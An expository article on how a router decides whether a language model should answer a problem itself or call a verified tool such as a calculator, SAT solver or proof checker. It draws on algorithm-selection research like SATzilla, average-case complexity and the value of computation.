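# Knowing when to hand a problem to a verified tool

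## The routing decision and why it looks circular

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, and people use it to answer questions, do sums, write code and prove theorems. Developers often connect the model to a tool, a separate program that the model can call while it works, such as a calculator, a search engine or a logic solver. For each problem, the model either answers on its own (*unaided*) or hands the problem to the tool and bases its reply on the result. The *router* makes this choice. It may be the model itself, a small classifier that runs beside it, or a fixed rule such as "send every product of numbers longer than four digits to the calculator". Problems that the router leaves to the model are *kept*, and the others are *handed over*.

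These choices differ in what the model would have to judge about itself. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts them under three questions in a benchmark of 18 tool-use settings. "Can I compute this?" covers arithmetic, where 235 × 48 is easy and a 5 × 5 determinant is hard. "Do I know this?" covers facts, from the capital of France to invented events that no training data could contain. "Can I execute this reliably?" covers procedures for which the model has all the rules, from predicting what a one-line program prints to tracing twenty rounds of an algorithm. A calculator or solver helps with computing and executing, while a search engine is the usual tool for missing facts.

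A tool that barely helps on average may still help a lot on the right problems. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to describe 500 people, places and other named things, and scored the factual accuracy of the replies. The model scored 0.85 without web search and 0.86 with a search on every request. A policy that chose the better of the two replies each time, with hindsight, scored 0.94 and searched on only 39% of requests. That score overstates what any real router could achieve, because it also counts differences due to luck.

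### What makes a tool verified

A *verified tool* is a program whose answer is guaranteed correct for the formal problem it receives, either by a proof about the program or by an independent check of the answer. A pocket calculator is a doubtful example, because most calculators keep only the first 10 to 20 significant digits of each number, and tiny errors can grow. Google's *Arithmetic in the Android M Calculator* cites sin(10¹⁵) + sin(10¹⁵ + π), which is exactly zero but which several online calculators evaluate as −0.00839670971.

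The Android calculator works to a stated guarantee instead, namely that the displayed result is off by less than one in the last digit shown. Suppose it has to add π and ⅓ on a ten-digit display. It computes both numbers to 11 digits, so each is off by at most one unit in the eleventh digit. Rounding the sum adds at most five more such units. The total is at most seven, and it would take ten to make one unit in the tenth digit. (The real program is more complicated, but this is the style of reasoning behind the guarantee.)

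A solver takes a set of logical constraints and looks for values that satisfy them all. If it finds some, anyone can check them by substituting them into the constraints. If it returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no values work, there are no values to check, and solvers have returned that answer wrongly. Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts (2025), in *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)*, cite numerous reports of such errors in a field whose programs help match kidney donors with patients. They favour proof logging, in which the solver writes out a proof along with its answer and a separate program checks the proof. The annual competition for solvers of true-or-false constraints has required proof logging in its main tracks for several years.

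Such a proof, or *certificate*, can be very short. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives one for four constraints on two true-or-false values:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate has two steps. The first is the claim that x is true, with constraints 1 and 2 cited as support. To test it, the checker assumes that x is false. Constraint 1 then forces y to be true, which violates constraint 2. The second step is a contradiction, with the first step and constraints 3 and 4 cited as support. Since x is true, constraint 3 forces y to be true, which violates constraint 4. The checker only follows the citations and does no searching, so it is small enough for someone to prove correct.

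Proof checkers do this job for mathematics in general. Lean is a programming language and proof checker whose core program, the kernel, tests each proof against the rules of a formal logic. According to Lean's manual, the check is meaningful only if the formal statement matches the informal claim the user had in mind, which no kernel can test.

The guarantees are strong but not absolute. Philipp found defects in three proof checkers and in five solvers that could wrongly report "unsatisfiable". In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) set out to verify a checker for Lean in Lean itself, and the work exposed one bug that threatened soundness. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes another bug, which could let the official kernel accept a proof of a falsehood if someone bypassed the normal front end. A repository about the Collatz conjecture even passed a week-old version of an independently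 written checker, which had an unrelated bug. The guarantees therefore depend on a small trusted core, in which people occasionally find bugs.

Web search has no such core, because the pages it returns may be irrelevant, out of date or wrong, and the same query can return different results. Wu and colleagues looked at 150 requests that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had answered with high accuracy unaided. Forcing a search lowered the score on 48 of them. On plain multiplication problems, a calculator did little harm when the model used it successfully. A router has to account for the quality of a search engine's answer, whereas with a verified tool the remaining risks are that the problem reaches the tool in the wrong form or that the model misuses the result.

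### The argument that routing is circular

There is a simple argument that nobody can make this choice well:

1. To route a problem well, the router must know whether the unaided model would get it wrong.
2. To know whether the model would get it wrong, the router must know the right answer.
3. On the problems that matter, only the tool supplies the right answer.
4. So the router cannot route well without calling the tool first, and by then there is nothing left to decide.

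The conclusion follows if the premises hold. Premise 3 is close to true by construction, since nobody needs a tool for answers that the model reliably has. Premise 1 is stronger than a practical router needs, since a router that is right most of the time can still save many calls. But weakening "know" to "have good evidence" does not by itself answer the argument, because a defender can weaken premise 2 in the same way and say that good evidence of failure requires good evidence about the answer. Premise 2 is therefore the one to examine.

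Psychologists have debated a similar circularity. Kruger and Dunning, known for finding that the least skilled people overrate themselves most, proposed that judging one's performance takes the same mental resources as performing. For instance, the knowledge needed to tell whether a sentence is grammatical is the knowledge needed to write a grammatical one. Unskilled people would then carry a "dual burden", because whatever makes them perform badly also keeps them from noticing it. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, tested this on 151 students and graduates, who solved 90 visual puzzles and rated their confidence after each one. Poor performers had less information on which to base their ratings, but they used it as efficiently as good performers did and were appropriately less confident. The pattern Kruger and Dunning found came overwhelmingly from the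 performance scores themselves, not from differences in self-insight.

This evidence concerns people's confidence after they have answered, so it applies to language models only by analogy. But it does mean that we cannot cite psychology in support of premise 2.

### Solving, predicting and checking

Premise 2 sounds plausible because it treats three different abilities as one. One problem that Wu and colleagues set is to multiply 4,834,314,033,913 by itself. *Solving* it means producing all 26 digits of the product. *Predicting failure* means judging in advance that the model will get some digit wrong. The length of the number and a record of how the model does at that length may be enough to judge this without working out the product. *Checking* means judging a proposed answer. The product must end in 9, because 3 × 3 = 9, so anyone can reject an answer that ends in 4 without doing the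 full multiplication.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example of how a model can predict whether it will solve a problem without solving it. A small model that has learned no Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori. A model that has learned some Māori has a harder task, because it must estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Failure is easiest to predict when the problem is far beyond the model's abilities.

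Measurements on real tasks also show that prediction is possible, if imperfect. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks and, in a separate run, had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most tended to give higher probabilities to the tasks they solved. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can predict success in mathematics and coding from a model's internal activations before it writes anything. A defender of premise 2 might reply that the model has already worked out the answer internally by then, which is possible for a one-word answer but hard to believe for a whole computer program.

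A model's ability to check a solution can also differ from its ability to solve the problem, though the evidence here is thinner. In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) had models solve problems and, separately, look for the first error in someone else's solution. One problem gives a + b = 7 and a³ + b³ = 42 and asks for 1/a + 1/b. GPT-4 failed to solve it, yet correctly approved a worked solution that arrived at 21/43 and gave sound reasons. However, the solution contained no error, so a model that approved everything would also have passed. In other cases, GPT-4 solved a problem but misidentified where the first error occurred in a faulty solution. In general, both models tested were better at assessing solutions to problems they could solve themselves.

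So the three abilities overlap but are not the same, and premise 2 is false as a general claim. (It is for complexity theory to determine how little computation a check can take, and whether a weak router can avoid all error by sometimes answering "don't know".) There is still an empirical worry that a model may have the least evidence about its failures on exactly the problems where it fails unexpectedly.

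### Overuse and underuse

A model *needs* the tool for a problem when its unaided answer would not be good enough. The router can err by *overuse*, calling the tool when it isn't needed, or by *underuse*, not calling it when it is. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that on arithmetic, the open model Qwen3-8B had an overuse rate of 38.2%, while another open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had an underuse rate of 39.0%. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen3-8B underused the tool more often than it overused it. A blanket instruction to call the tool more, or less, would therefore help one model and hurt another.

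The two errors are not equally harmful. Overusing a verified tool mainly wastes money and time, since a right answer usually stays right, but it can also reduce accuracy. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) finds that needless calls lower accuracy on simple reasoning tasks, and that even top models, when offered only irrelevant tools, called one about 20% of the time. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Llama3.2-3B scored 0.02 on a set of word problems with large numbers when it called a calculator on 97% of them, and 0.14 when they capped its calls at 20% of the problems. The calculator was deterministic, but the model often failed to use it properly.

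Underusing the tool leads to wrong answers that look like any other answer to the person who receives them. For someone checking the safety of a railway signal, a wrong answer is far worse than the few seconds of computing wasted on an unnecessary call. But overuse can be worse if each call takes hours, or if the model often misstates problems to the tool.

### Thresholds, ranking and calibration

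Many routers score each problem, for example by estimating the probability that the model will fail unaided. Someone must then choose a *threshold*, and the router sends problems that score above it to the tool and leaves the rest to the model. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* illustrates this with a spam filter. If one email scores 0.99 and another 0.51, a threshold of 0.5 marks both as spam, while a threshold of 0.95 marks only the first. A threshold of 0.5 is usually a poor choice when one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

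A score can be good in two separate respects. One is ranking, which researchers often measure by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Google's *Classification* explains this as the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose the positive cases are two problems the model will fail, scored 0.9 and 0.4, and the negative cases are two it will solve, scored 0.6 and 0.1. Pairing each failure with each success gives four pairs, and the failure has the higher score in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

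The other respect is *calibration*, the agreement between predicted probabilities and what happens. In an example from the medical paper *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*, a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 30% probability of some event, and 30% of them go on to have it.

A score can rank problems usefully even when its probabilities are badly wrong. Dividing all four scores in the example by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.75, but a problem that was given a 90% chance of failure is now given 9%. Barkan and colleagues found a milder case, in which overconfident probabilities still ranked tasks better than chance. A router's builder can often correct for overconfidence by moving the threshold, given enough problems with known outcomes, but moving the threshold can't fix a score that ranks badly.

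### A running example

Suppose a company has 10,000 problems to answer. Its model gets 90% of them right unaided, so it would get 1,000 wrong if it answered them all itself. The company also has a verified tool that never makes a mistake on the formal problem it receives. But the model first has to translate each problem from ordinary language into the tool's input, a step called *formulation*, and it misstates 2% of them. For those, the tool correctly answers the wrong problem. If the router sent all 10,000 problems to the tool, 9,800 answers would be right and 200 wrong. These figures don't determine how many of the 200 misstated problems are among the 1,000 the model gets wrong unaided.

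## Whether a router can know less than the tool it calls

Computer scientists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, mostly without language models. *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (Rice, 1975) introduced the standard model, in which a selector tries to pick, for each problem, the best of several programs that could all attempt it. If a selector can choose well while doing much less work than those programs, then premise 2 fails in a setting where people have measured the results.

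### Rice's model

Kotthoff (2012), in *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems*, describes the model in its usual form, which has five parts:

- a problem space, which contains every problem x that might arrive
- features f(x), which are measurements of a problem, such as the number of digits in a sum
- a set of algorithms, which for a router are "answer unaided" and "call the tool"
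- a performance measure, which scores each algorithm on each problem
- a selection mapping S, which takes the features of a problem and returns an algorithm

The aim is to find a mapping S whose choices score well, though it need not be the best of all possible mappings. Rice also considered the best mapping from a limited family, which for a router might be every rule of the form "use the calculator above k digits". The harder part is finding features that separate the problems one algorithm handles well from those another does. Rice called this "one of the most important, yet nebulous, aspects" of the problem.

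Researchers judge a selector against two benchmarks, defined in *Automated Algorithm Selection* (Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues, 2018). The *single best solver* is the algorithm that does best overall when used for every problem. The *perfect selector* is hypothetical and always picks the best algorithm for each problem. A selector's score is the share of the gap between these two that it closes. In the 2014 competition for logic solvers, the best of 35 solvers solved 77% of 300 problems, and a perfect selector would have solved 92%, according to *ASlib* (Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues, 2015). A selector that solved 86% would have closed 9 of the 15 points, or 60% of the gap. *Automated Algorithm Selection* reports that leading selectors for problems of this type close between 25% and 96% of the gap.

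The same measures apply to the company with 10,000 problems. Answering everything unaided gives 9,000 right answers and sending everything to the tool gives 9,800, so the tool is the single best solver. A perfect selector would be wrong only where the model both fails unaided and misstates the problem to the tool, which could happen on anywhere from 0 to 200 problems. If misstatements are unrelated to difficulty, it happens on 2% of the 1,000 problems the model fails unaided, or 20, and the perfect selector gets 9,980 right. So a router for this company can add at most 200 right answers to the tool's 9,800. Its other benefit is saving calls, and how much that is worth depends on what a call costs.

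### Why perfect selection is impossible in general

Guo pointed out in *A Bayesian Approach for Automatic Algorithm Selection* that no program can always select the best algorithm for every problem and every set of algorithms. This follows from Rice's theorem, by a different Rice, the logician Henry Gordon Rice. Under the theorem, no program can determine, from the text of an arbitrary program, any non-trivial fact about what that program computes.

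For any program P, we can write an algorithm A that runs P to the end and then prints the right answer to the user's problem, and an algorithm B that immediately prints "don't know". If we prefer a right answer to "don't know", and "don't know" to waiting forever, then A is the better choice exactly when P eventually stops. A perfect selector could therefore tell us whether any given program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do that.

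Undecidability is less of a problem for routers than it sounds. Language models always stop because developers cap the length of their output, and people put time limits on solvers. Once every candidate has a time limit, a perfect selector can run them all to the limit and compare the results. This selector is useless because it takes more computation than solving the problem, but its existence means that the real obstacle for a router is the amount of computation rather than undecidability.

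A selector can also be useful without being right about every problem. Guo noted that the theorem doesn't rule out learning a selector from records of how algorithms performed on past problems. Bischl and colleagues define the goal as a mapping s that gives the best *expected* performance, E[m(i, s(i))], on problems i drawn from a distribution D. The measure m has to include the computation the features require. Such a selector can fail on contrived pairs like A and B above and still do well, as long as those pairs are rare.

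The "No Free Lunch" theorems, which show that all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, raise a similar worry. Kotthoff observes that this would apply to selectors too, so whatever a selector gained on some problems it would lose on others. But Kerschke and colleagues point out that for search problems the result strictly holds only if the problems can be completely arbitrary, whereas the ones people care about have compact descriptions and hence some structure. In practice, though, a selector's record is evidence only about problems like those in the record, so a company whose mix of problems changes has to measure the selector's performance again.

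### SATzilla

SATzilla is the best-documented case of a selector that knows less than its tools. It chooses among solvers for sets of true-or-false constraints like the four in the last section. Such a set is called a formula, and the solvers' task is called satisfiability, or SAT.

The ratio of constraints to variables gives a clue to how hard a formula is before anyone tries to solve it. Almost any choice of values works when there are few constraints, and contradictions appear quickly when there are very many. Hard random formulas cluster in between, and difficulty can change suddenly as the ratio passes a certain point. Kotthoff cites work in which features related to this change were enough by themselves to build reasonably good predictors. Counting constraints and variables takes almost no time and does not reveal whether the formula has a solution.

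Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011), in *SATzilla*, describe how the system works. Its builders first collect formulas like the ones they expect to meet, run every candidate solver on them and record the run times. They then fit a separate predictor for each solver. When a new formula arrives, SATzilla goes through these steps:

1. It runs two solvers for a short fixed time, in case the formula is easy.
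2. It computes the features. If this fails or takes too long, it runs a backup solver chosen in advance.
3. It predicts each solver's run time from the features.
4. It runs the solver with the best prediction. If that one crashes, it runs the next best.

The predictor is simple. It estimates the logarithm of the run time, because run times for hard problems vary so widely that a few huge ones would otherwise dominate. The builders pick out useful features, add products of pairs of features, and pick again. They then compute one weight per feature by a standard method, ridge regression:

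w = (δI + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀy

Each row of the table Φ holds the features of one training formula, y holds the logarithms of the solver's run times, I is the identity matrix, and δ = 0.001 is a constant that discourages large weights. For a new formula, the predicted logarithm of the run time is the weighted sum of its features.

SATzilla won two second places and one third place in the 2003 SAT competition, and three gold medals, one silver and one bronze in 2007, when more than 30 solvers entered. *Results* of SAT Challenge 2012 names it the best portfolio approach in the main track for practical applications. Selectors did so well that they began to crowd out new solvers, and Bischl and colleagues report that from 2013 the SAT competitions excluded entries that explicitly combined more than two solvers.

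The most informative figures come from 2011, when SATzilla's developers entered it in a separate analysis track. Xu, Hutter and colleagues built selectors from that year's solvers, tested them on formulas held back from training and compared them with a perfect selector over the same solvers (*Detailed SATzilla Results from the Data Analysis Track*, 2011). Each formula had a limit of 5,000 seconds of processor time.

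| Type of formula | Solved by the competition winner | Solved by SATzilla | Solved by a perfect selector | Average time to compute features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 71.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% | 158.5 s |
| Crafted | 54.3% | 66.0% | 73.7% | 51.8 s |
| Random | 68.0% | 80.8% | 82.0% | 31.4 s |

With each category's winner as the baseline, SATzilla closed 29% of the gap on application formulas, 60% on crafted ones and 91% on random ones. This isn't quite the usual measure, because 3S, which won the crafted and random categories, was itself a portfolio. SATzilla also had data that the competitors lacked. It did worst on application formulas, which come from practical use and whose features took longest to compute.

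A defender of premise 2 could object that SATzilla does some solving before it chooses a solver. This is partly true. Some of its 115 features come from short trial runs of solving methods, and on random formulas one solver, run briefly at the start, solved 47.6% of the formulas that any candidate could solve. But a trial run is far from a solution. On application formulas, computing the features took about 3% of the time limit. The objection suggests a router design that takes little compute, in which the router makes a short attempt first and uses what happens as evidence.

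### When choosing costs more than it saves

A selector has to be fast relative to the methods it chooses among. Guo tried to choose among five methods of sorting a list, using features such as its length and how nearly sorted it already was. A Bayesian network, a model of how the features and the best method depend on one another, chose correctly 90.61% of the time, but it took 14,845 microseconds, more time than it saved. A decision tree, a short series of if-then rules, was right 90.03% of the time, took 43 microseconds, and gave the best overall performance. On a much harder problem, finding the most probable explanation of some evidence, a Bayesian network was right only 76.08% of the time but still did better than using any one method alone, because choosing took negligible time compared with solving the problem. A calculator call is more like sorting, and a long proof search is more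 like the second problem.

Current work faces the same limit. In *Using Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Algorithm Selection in Constraint Optimisation*, Pellegrino and Mauro (2026) represent each problem as a graph of variables and constraints and use its structure as features. They leave out the variables' possible values because including them could make the graph impractically large. In one competition problem, a single variable has 3,646,705 possible values. They also avoid graph neural networks, which need a lot of training data and take time to run.

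Another option, a *parallel portfolio*, avoids the choice by running all the candidates at once and stopping when one solves the problem. With n processors for n candidates, the user waits hardly longer than with a perfect selector. On a single processor that switches between them, the wait is about n times as long as the best candidate would need alone.

Whether running solvers in parallel beats choosing one depends mainly on how slow a wrong choice is. Suppose there are two solvers, and on each problem one takes 10 seconds and the other 1,000. Switching between them on one processor solves the problem in about 20 seconds. A selector that picks the faster one with probability p takes 10p + 1,000(1 − p) seconds on average, even if choosing takes no time. That is below 20 only when p is above about 0.99. If the slower solver took 30 seconds instead of 1,000, any p above 0.5 would be enough.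 A parallel portfolio is therefore attractive when there are few candidates, idle processors, or occasional very long run times that the features do not predict. With many candidates, it requires a lot of computation. Kerschke and colleagues also describe a compromise in which a selector picks several solvers to run in parallel, so that one poor pick matters less.

Solver portfolios work because the user can accept whichever answer comes first. A language model will often finish before a verified tool whether it is right or wrong, so running both saves waiting time only if the system can confirm the model's answer before the tool finishes. SATzilla's evidence has a similar limitation. Its selector predicts how long a solver will take, and a bad choice wastes time or leaves the formula unsolved, but when a router wrongly leaves a problem with the model, the user gets a wrong answer.

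### Silent errors and "don't know"

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has exact definitions for this difference. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, consider questions with a yes-or-no answer. Write L(x) for the right answer to question x, and suppose that questions come from a distribution D. There are two ways in which an algorithm A can be good most of the time:

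- A *heuristic algorithm* with error probability δ always answers, and the chance that A(x) differs from L(x) is at most δ.
- An *errorless algorithm* with failure probability δ answers either L(x) or "don't know", and the chance of "don't know" is at most δ.

With an errorless algorithm, a router can keep the problems that the algorithm answers and hand over those on which it outputs "don't know", and no kept problem will have a wrong answer. If the company's model were errorless with a failure probability of 10%, its own output would identify the 1,000 problems to hand over. A heuristic with an error probability of 10% is also right on 9,000 problems, but its output doesn't show which ones.

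Bogdanov and Trevisan note that it is easy to turn an errorless algorithm into a heuristic. Replacing every "don't know" with an arbitrary answer gives an error probability of at most δ. If a coin flip chooses the answer, about half the guesses are right and the bound falls to δ/2. The reverse is hard because the conversion discards information about which answers are reliable.

Adding a time limit to an exact method is a reliable way to get an errorless algorithm. Suppose the method is never wrong but sometimes slow, and the chance it needs t steps or more is at most p/t^ε for some numbers p and ε. If we stop it after (p/δ)^(1/ε) steps and print "don't know" when it hasn't finished, the chance of getting "don't know" is at most δ. With p = 100, ε = 1/2 and δ = 1%, the limit is 10,000², or 100 million steps. The method doesn't have to estimate its own ability, because the time limit determines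 when it gives up. Unfortunately, a language model doesn't reliably slow down on problems it would get wrong, so a fast answer isn't guaranteed to be right.

An algorithm can also have a low error rate while ignoring its input. *Roughly Polynomial Time* (Faragó, 2016) gives the example of deciding whether a network has a route that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. No known method does this quickly in all cases. But all except an exponentially small fraction of networks have such a route, so an algorithm that always answers "yes" is almost never wrong. It cannot identify the exceptions, as an errorless algorithm would have to.

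Even a low rate of "don't know" can mislead, because it depends on which problems one counts. Faragó proves that, for a very large class of problems, a suitable relabelling of the inputs gives an errorless algorithm that says "don't know" on an exponentially small fraction of them. The relabelling fills most of the space with inputs whose answer is easy to read off, for instance because an odd digit sum means "yes". The original hard problems appear only in the rare inputs whose second half repeats the first. The algorithm is no better at those problems than before. A router's test set can mislead in the same way if it is filled with easy questions.

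Theory also limits how few errors a fast algorithm can make on NP-hard problems. An algorithm is "fast" here if its running time grows at most like a fixed power of the input's length n. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Hemaspaandra and Williams (2012), in *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms*, explain that if a fast, non-random algorithm for an NP-hard problem erred on at most n³ inputs of each length, or any other fixed power of n, then P would equal NP. Every problem with quickly checkable solutions could then also be solved quickly. Most theorists doubt that P equals NP, but the question is still open. The result also covers algorithms that never give a wrong answer but sometimes return "don't know", if each "don't know" is counted as an error.

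The bound applies to the number of errors, not their rate. There are about 10³⁰ inputs of 100 bits, so an algorithm that was wrong on one in 10¹⁵ would be excellent in practice and still be wrong about 10¹⁵ times. The theorem means that nobody should expect a fast method to be right on all but a handful of inputs to an NP-hard problem, but it doesn't rule out a good router for the problems a company actually receives.

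### Checking an answer with less work than finding it

A heuristic can become errorless if something catches its mistakes. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced a definition of such a *checker*, which Hirahara and Santhanam (2022), in *Errorless Versus Error-Prone Average-Case Complexity*, restate. A checker C for a yes-or-no problem uses random numbers and can put questions to another program A, which nobody has to trust. It must meet two conditions for every question x:

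1. If A is always right, C gives the right answer with probability at least 3/4.
2. Whatever A does, C gives either the right answer or "don't know" with probability at least 3/4.

Repeating the procedure and taking the most common result brings both probabilities close to 1. The second condition removes the circularity because it holds even if program A is wrong on every input or was written to deceive the checker. If A is a language model, "don't know" becomes the signal to call the tool. The router can then detect that the model's answer is unreliable without having the tool's answer, contrary to premise 2. It still has to spend compute on the model's attempt first.

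The definition covers yes-or-no problems, but the idea also works for longer answers. Take again the multiplication of 4,834,314,033,913 by itself. The right product is

23,370,592,178,488,182,514,091,569.

An old check uses remainders after division by 9, which one can find by adding up digits repeatedly. The digits of the original number add up to 46, then 10, then 1, so its remainder is 1. The product should then leave a remainder of 1 × 1 = 1. The product's digits add up to 118, then 10, then 1, so it passes. If the model had written 8 instead of 9 at the end, the first sum would be 117, a multiple of 9, and the check would fail.

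A wrong answer passes the check whenever it differs from the right one by a multiple of 9. If errors were random, about one wrong answer in nine would pass, but they needn't be random. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of 9, so an answer with ...187,488... in place of ...178,488... would pass. Dividing by 101 catches this error. The original number leaves a remainder of 28, and 28 × 28 = 784 leaves 77, as does the right product. The answer with swapped digits leaves 88.

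Drawing the divisor at random after the model has answered avoids relying on luck. There are 1,061 four-digit primes to draw from. If the model's answer is wrong and has at most 26 digits, it differs from the right answer by less than 10²⁶. At most eight of these primes can divide that difference, because the product of any nine exceeds 10²⁷. So the chance of missing the error is at most 8/1,061, or about 0.75%. Three independent draws reduce it to less than one in two million. These bounds hold whatever kind of mistake the model makes.

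The check also takes less computation than the multiplication when the numbers are long. The school method for two 1,000-digit numbers takes a million single-digit multiplications. Finding a remainder takes one pass along the digits, so the check goes through about 4,000 digits per prime. In practice this saves little, because a computer that can find remainders can also multiply. The method is far more useful when finding an answer takes a long search. A solver may take an hour to find values that satisfy a formula, while checking them by substitution takes a fraction of a second. If a model proposes such values unaided, a tiny program can test them and call the solver only if they fail.

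### Where nobody knows a cheap check

When a model claims that no values satisfy a formula, the checker has no values to substitute, just as with a solver's "unsatisfiable". A claim that a delivery route is the shortest possible is also hard to check, because adding up the route's length doesn't rule out a shorter one. The model could write a certificate to support either claim, like the two-step one in the last section, but certificates can be very long.

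A checker might fill the gap by asking the untrusted program random questions, which Blum and Kannan's definition allows. Whether such a checker exists for NP-complete problems (NP-hard problems whose solutions are quick to check) is a long-standing open question, according to Hirahara and Santhanam. The best known methods need a program that can count *how many* sets of values satisfy a formula. Such a program is much more powerful than a SAT solver, so checking a "no" this way would take a stronger tool than finding it.

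This is nearly the same question as whether heuristics can be made errorless. Hirahara and Santhanam consider a common type of conversion method, in which all queries are fixed before any are answered. They prove that, for NP-complete problems, a general method of this type for converting heuristics into errorless algorithms exists if and only if a checker exists that works on average. They also show that every NP-complete problem has a weaker kind of checker, but it can make mistakes on some inputs, so it doesn't provide the guarantee a router needs.

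The results are more encouraging for easier problems. Hirahara and Santhanam compare P, the class of problems with fast algorithms, with what very shallow circuits can do. The number of layers in these circuits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If they could solve every problem in P on average with occasional silent errors, they could also do so without errors by occasionally outputting "don't know". The proof uses a search for a solution that always exists and is easy to check, such as a full record of the computation. This is the closest theoretical result to a weak router in front of a stronger tool, and it shows that the weak side can avoid silent errors under this condition. The condition is a strong one, because it requires the circuits to already do well on all of P.

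For NP, there is evidence that proving the two notions equivalent would be difficult. In *Finding Errorless Pessiland in Error-Prone Heuristica*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2022) construct an imaginary world in which all programs can consult the same extra source of answers, called an oracle. In that world, fast heuristics solve NP problems on average, but errorless algorithms cannot, even with far more computing power. Many standard proofs stay valid when every program has access to an oracle. No proof of that kind can establish the equivalence for NP, because it would also have to hold in the imaginary world, where the two notions differ. This doesn't tell us whether they are equivalent in our world.

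Much of cryptography depends on the same difference between algorithms that may err and errorless ones. Liu and Pass (2023), in *Toward Basing Cryptography on the Hardness of EXP*, study the problem of deciding whether a string of bits has a short description, counting the time needed to rebuild the string as well as the description's length. If this problem is hard on average even for algorithms that may err, then some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, at least for infinitely many input lengths. Cryptography needs functions of that kind. If the problem is hard on average only for errorless algorithms, it follows only that some problems solvable in exponential time have no fast randomised solution, a much weaker statement that theorists widely believe. The converse of each implication also holds. More recently, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (October 2026), in *The Gap Between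 Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, proved a result about a related description problem for both kinds of algorithm, but needed a different argument for each.

A router that accepts a model's answer of "no such values" or "nothing shorter exists" without a certificate usually has to rely on prediction, as SATzilla does. The evidence for such a prediction is an average over many similar problems, which can't guarantee that a particular answer is correct.

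## Weighing a tool call against its cost

A router that relies on prediction has to decide based on probabilities. If the unaided model has an 8% chance of failing on a problem, whether to call the tool depends on the resources the call would use and the value of a right answer. Making this choice is *metareasoning*, or reasoning about reasoning. Schut and Wooldridge's *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* illustrates it with chess, where picking an opening move is ordinary reasoning and deciding whether the opening deserves any thought is metareasoning. The paper also describes MYCIN, an early program that advised doctors on infections. If a laboratory test took 48 hours, MYCIN could not decide sooner, although a doctor often had to.

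### What a computation is worth

The idea of pricing a computation like any other source of information goes back to the 1960s. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, credit James Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good, who each proposed in 1968 that a program should choose its computations by how much they improve the decision that follows. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this into the *value of computation*, which De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write as

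VOC(c, b) = E[ max E[U(a′) | b′] − max E[U(a) | b] ] − cost(c)

Here b is what the agent believes now, c is a computation it could perform, and b′ is what it would believe afterwards. U(a) is how well an action a turns out, each "max" picks the best action, and the outer E averages over the possible results of c. So the value of a computation is the expected worth of the best action after it, minus the worth of the best action now, minus the cost. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

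*I Don't Want to Think about it Now* (2011) applies the idea to deciding whether a number is prime. Someone who knows the answer has an expected payoff of 10. If their best option without it is worth about 1, the answer is worth close to 9. It is worth much less to someone who already has a good method.

A computation can also be informative and still worthless. Checking a sum on a second calculator may raise a user's confidence from 94% to 99.9%, but the extra certainty has no value if the user would give the same answer whatever the second calculator displayed. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) shows that information gain equals the one-step value of a computation when the final decision is a probability and the penalty is log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the truth). For other kinds of decision the two can differ, so a router that always makes the most informative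 call may waste money.

### The threshold rule

For a single tool call the formula becomes very simple. Let V be how much better a right answer is than a wrong one, p the chance that the unaided answer is right, q the chance that the answer is right if the problem goes to the tool, and k the cost of the call. Without the call, the best available action is to give the unaided answer, which is worth pV. With it, the system gives the tool's answer, which is worth qV on average. The value of the call is therefore (q − p)V − k, and the router should call when

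(q − p)V > k.

Suppose the tool route is right 98% of the time and a call costs 5% of V. If p is the unaided model's chance of success, the router should call the tool when 0.98 − p is more than 0.05, which means when p is below 93%. If p is 94%, the router should keep the problem even though the tool is more reliable, because the call would gain only 4% of V and cost 5%.

V has to include any harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one does 10 units of harm, V is 11. A call cost of 0.05 is then less than half a percent of V, and the threshold rises to about 97.5%. If a call costs half of V, the threshold falls to 48%.

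The rule treats the cost of a call as a fixed amount to subtract. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter by Russell and Wefald, lists the simplifying assumption that the cost of time depends only on how long the computation takes and not on which action follows. A deadline violates this assumption, because a late answer may be useless. One remedy is for the model to use its unaided answer if the tool is too slow. Suppose the tool finishes in time on 60% of problems, and its speed is unrelated to whether the model is right. The gain from calling is then 0.6 × (0.98 − p), and the threshold drops from 93% to just under 90%.

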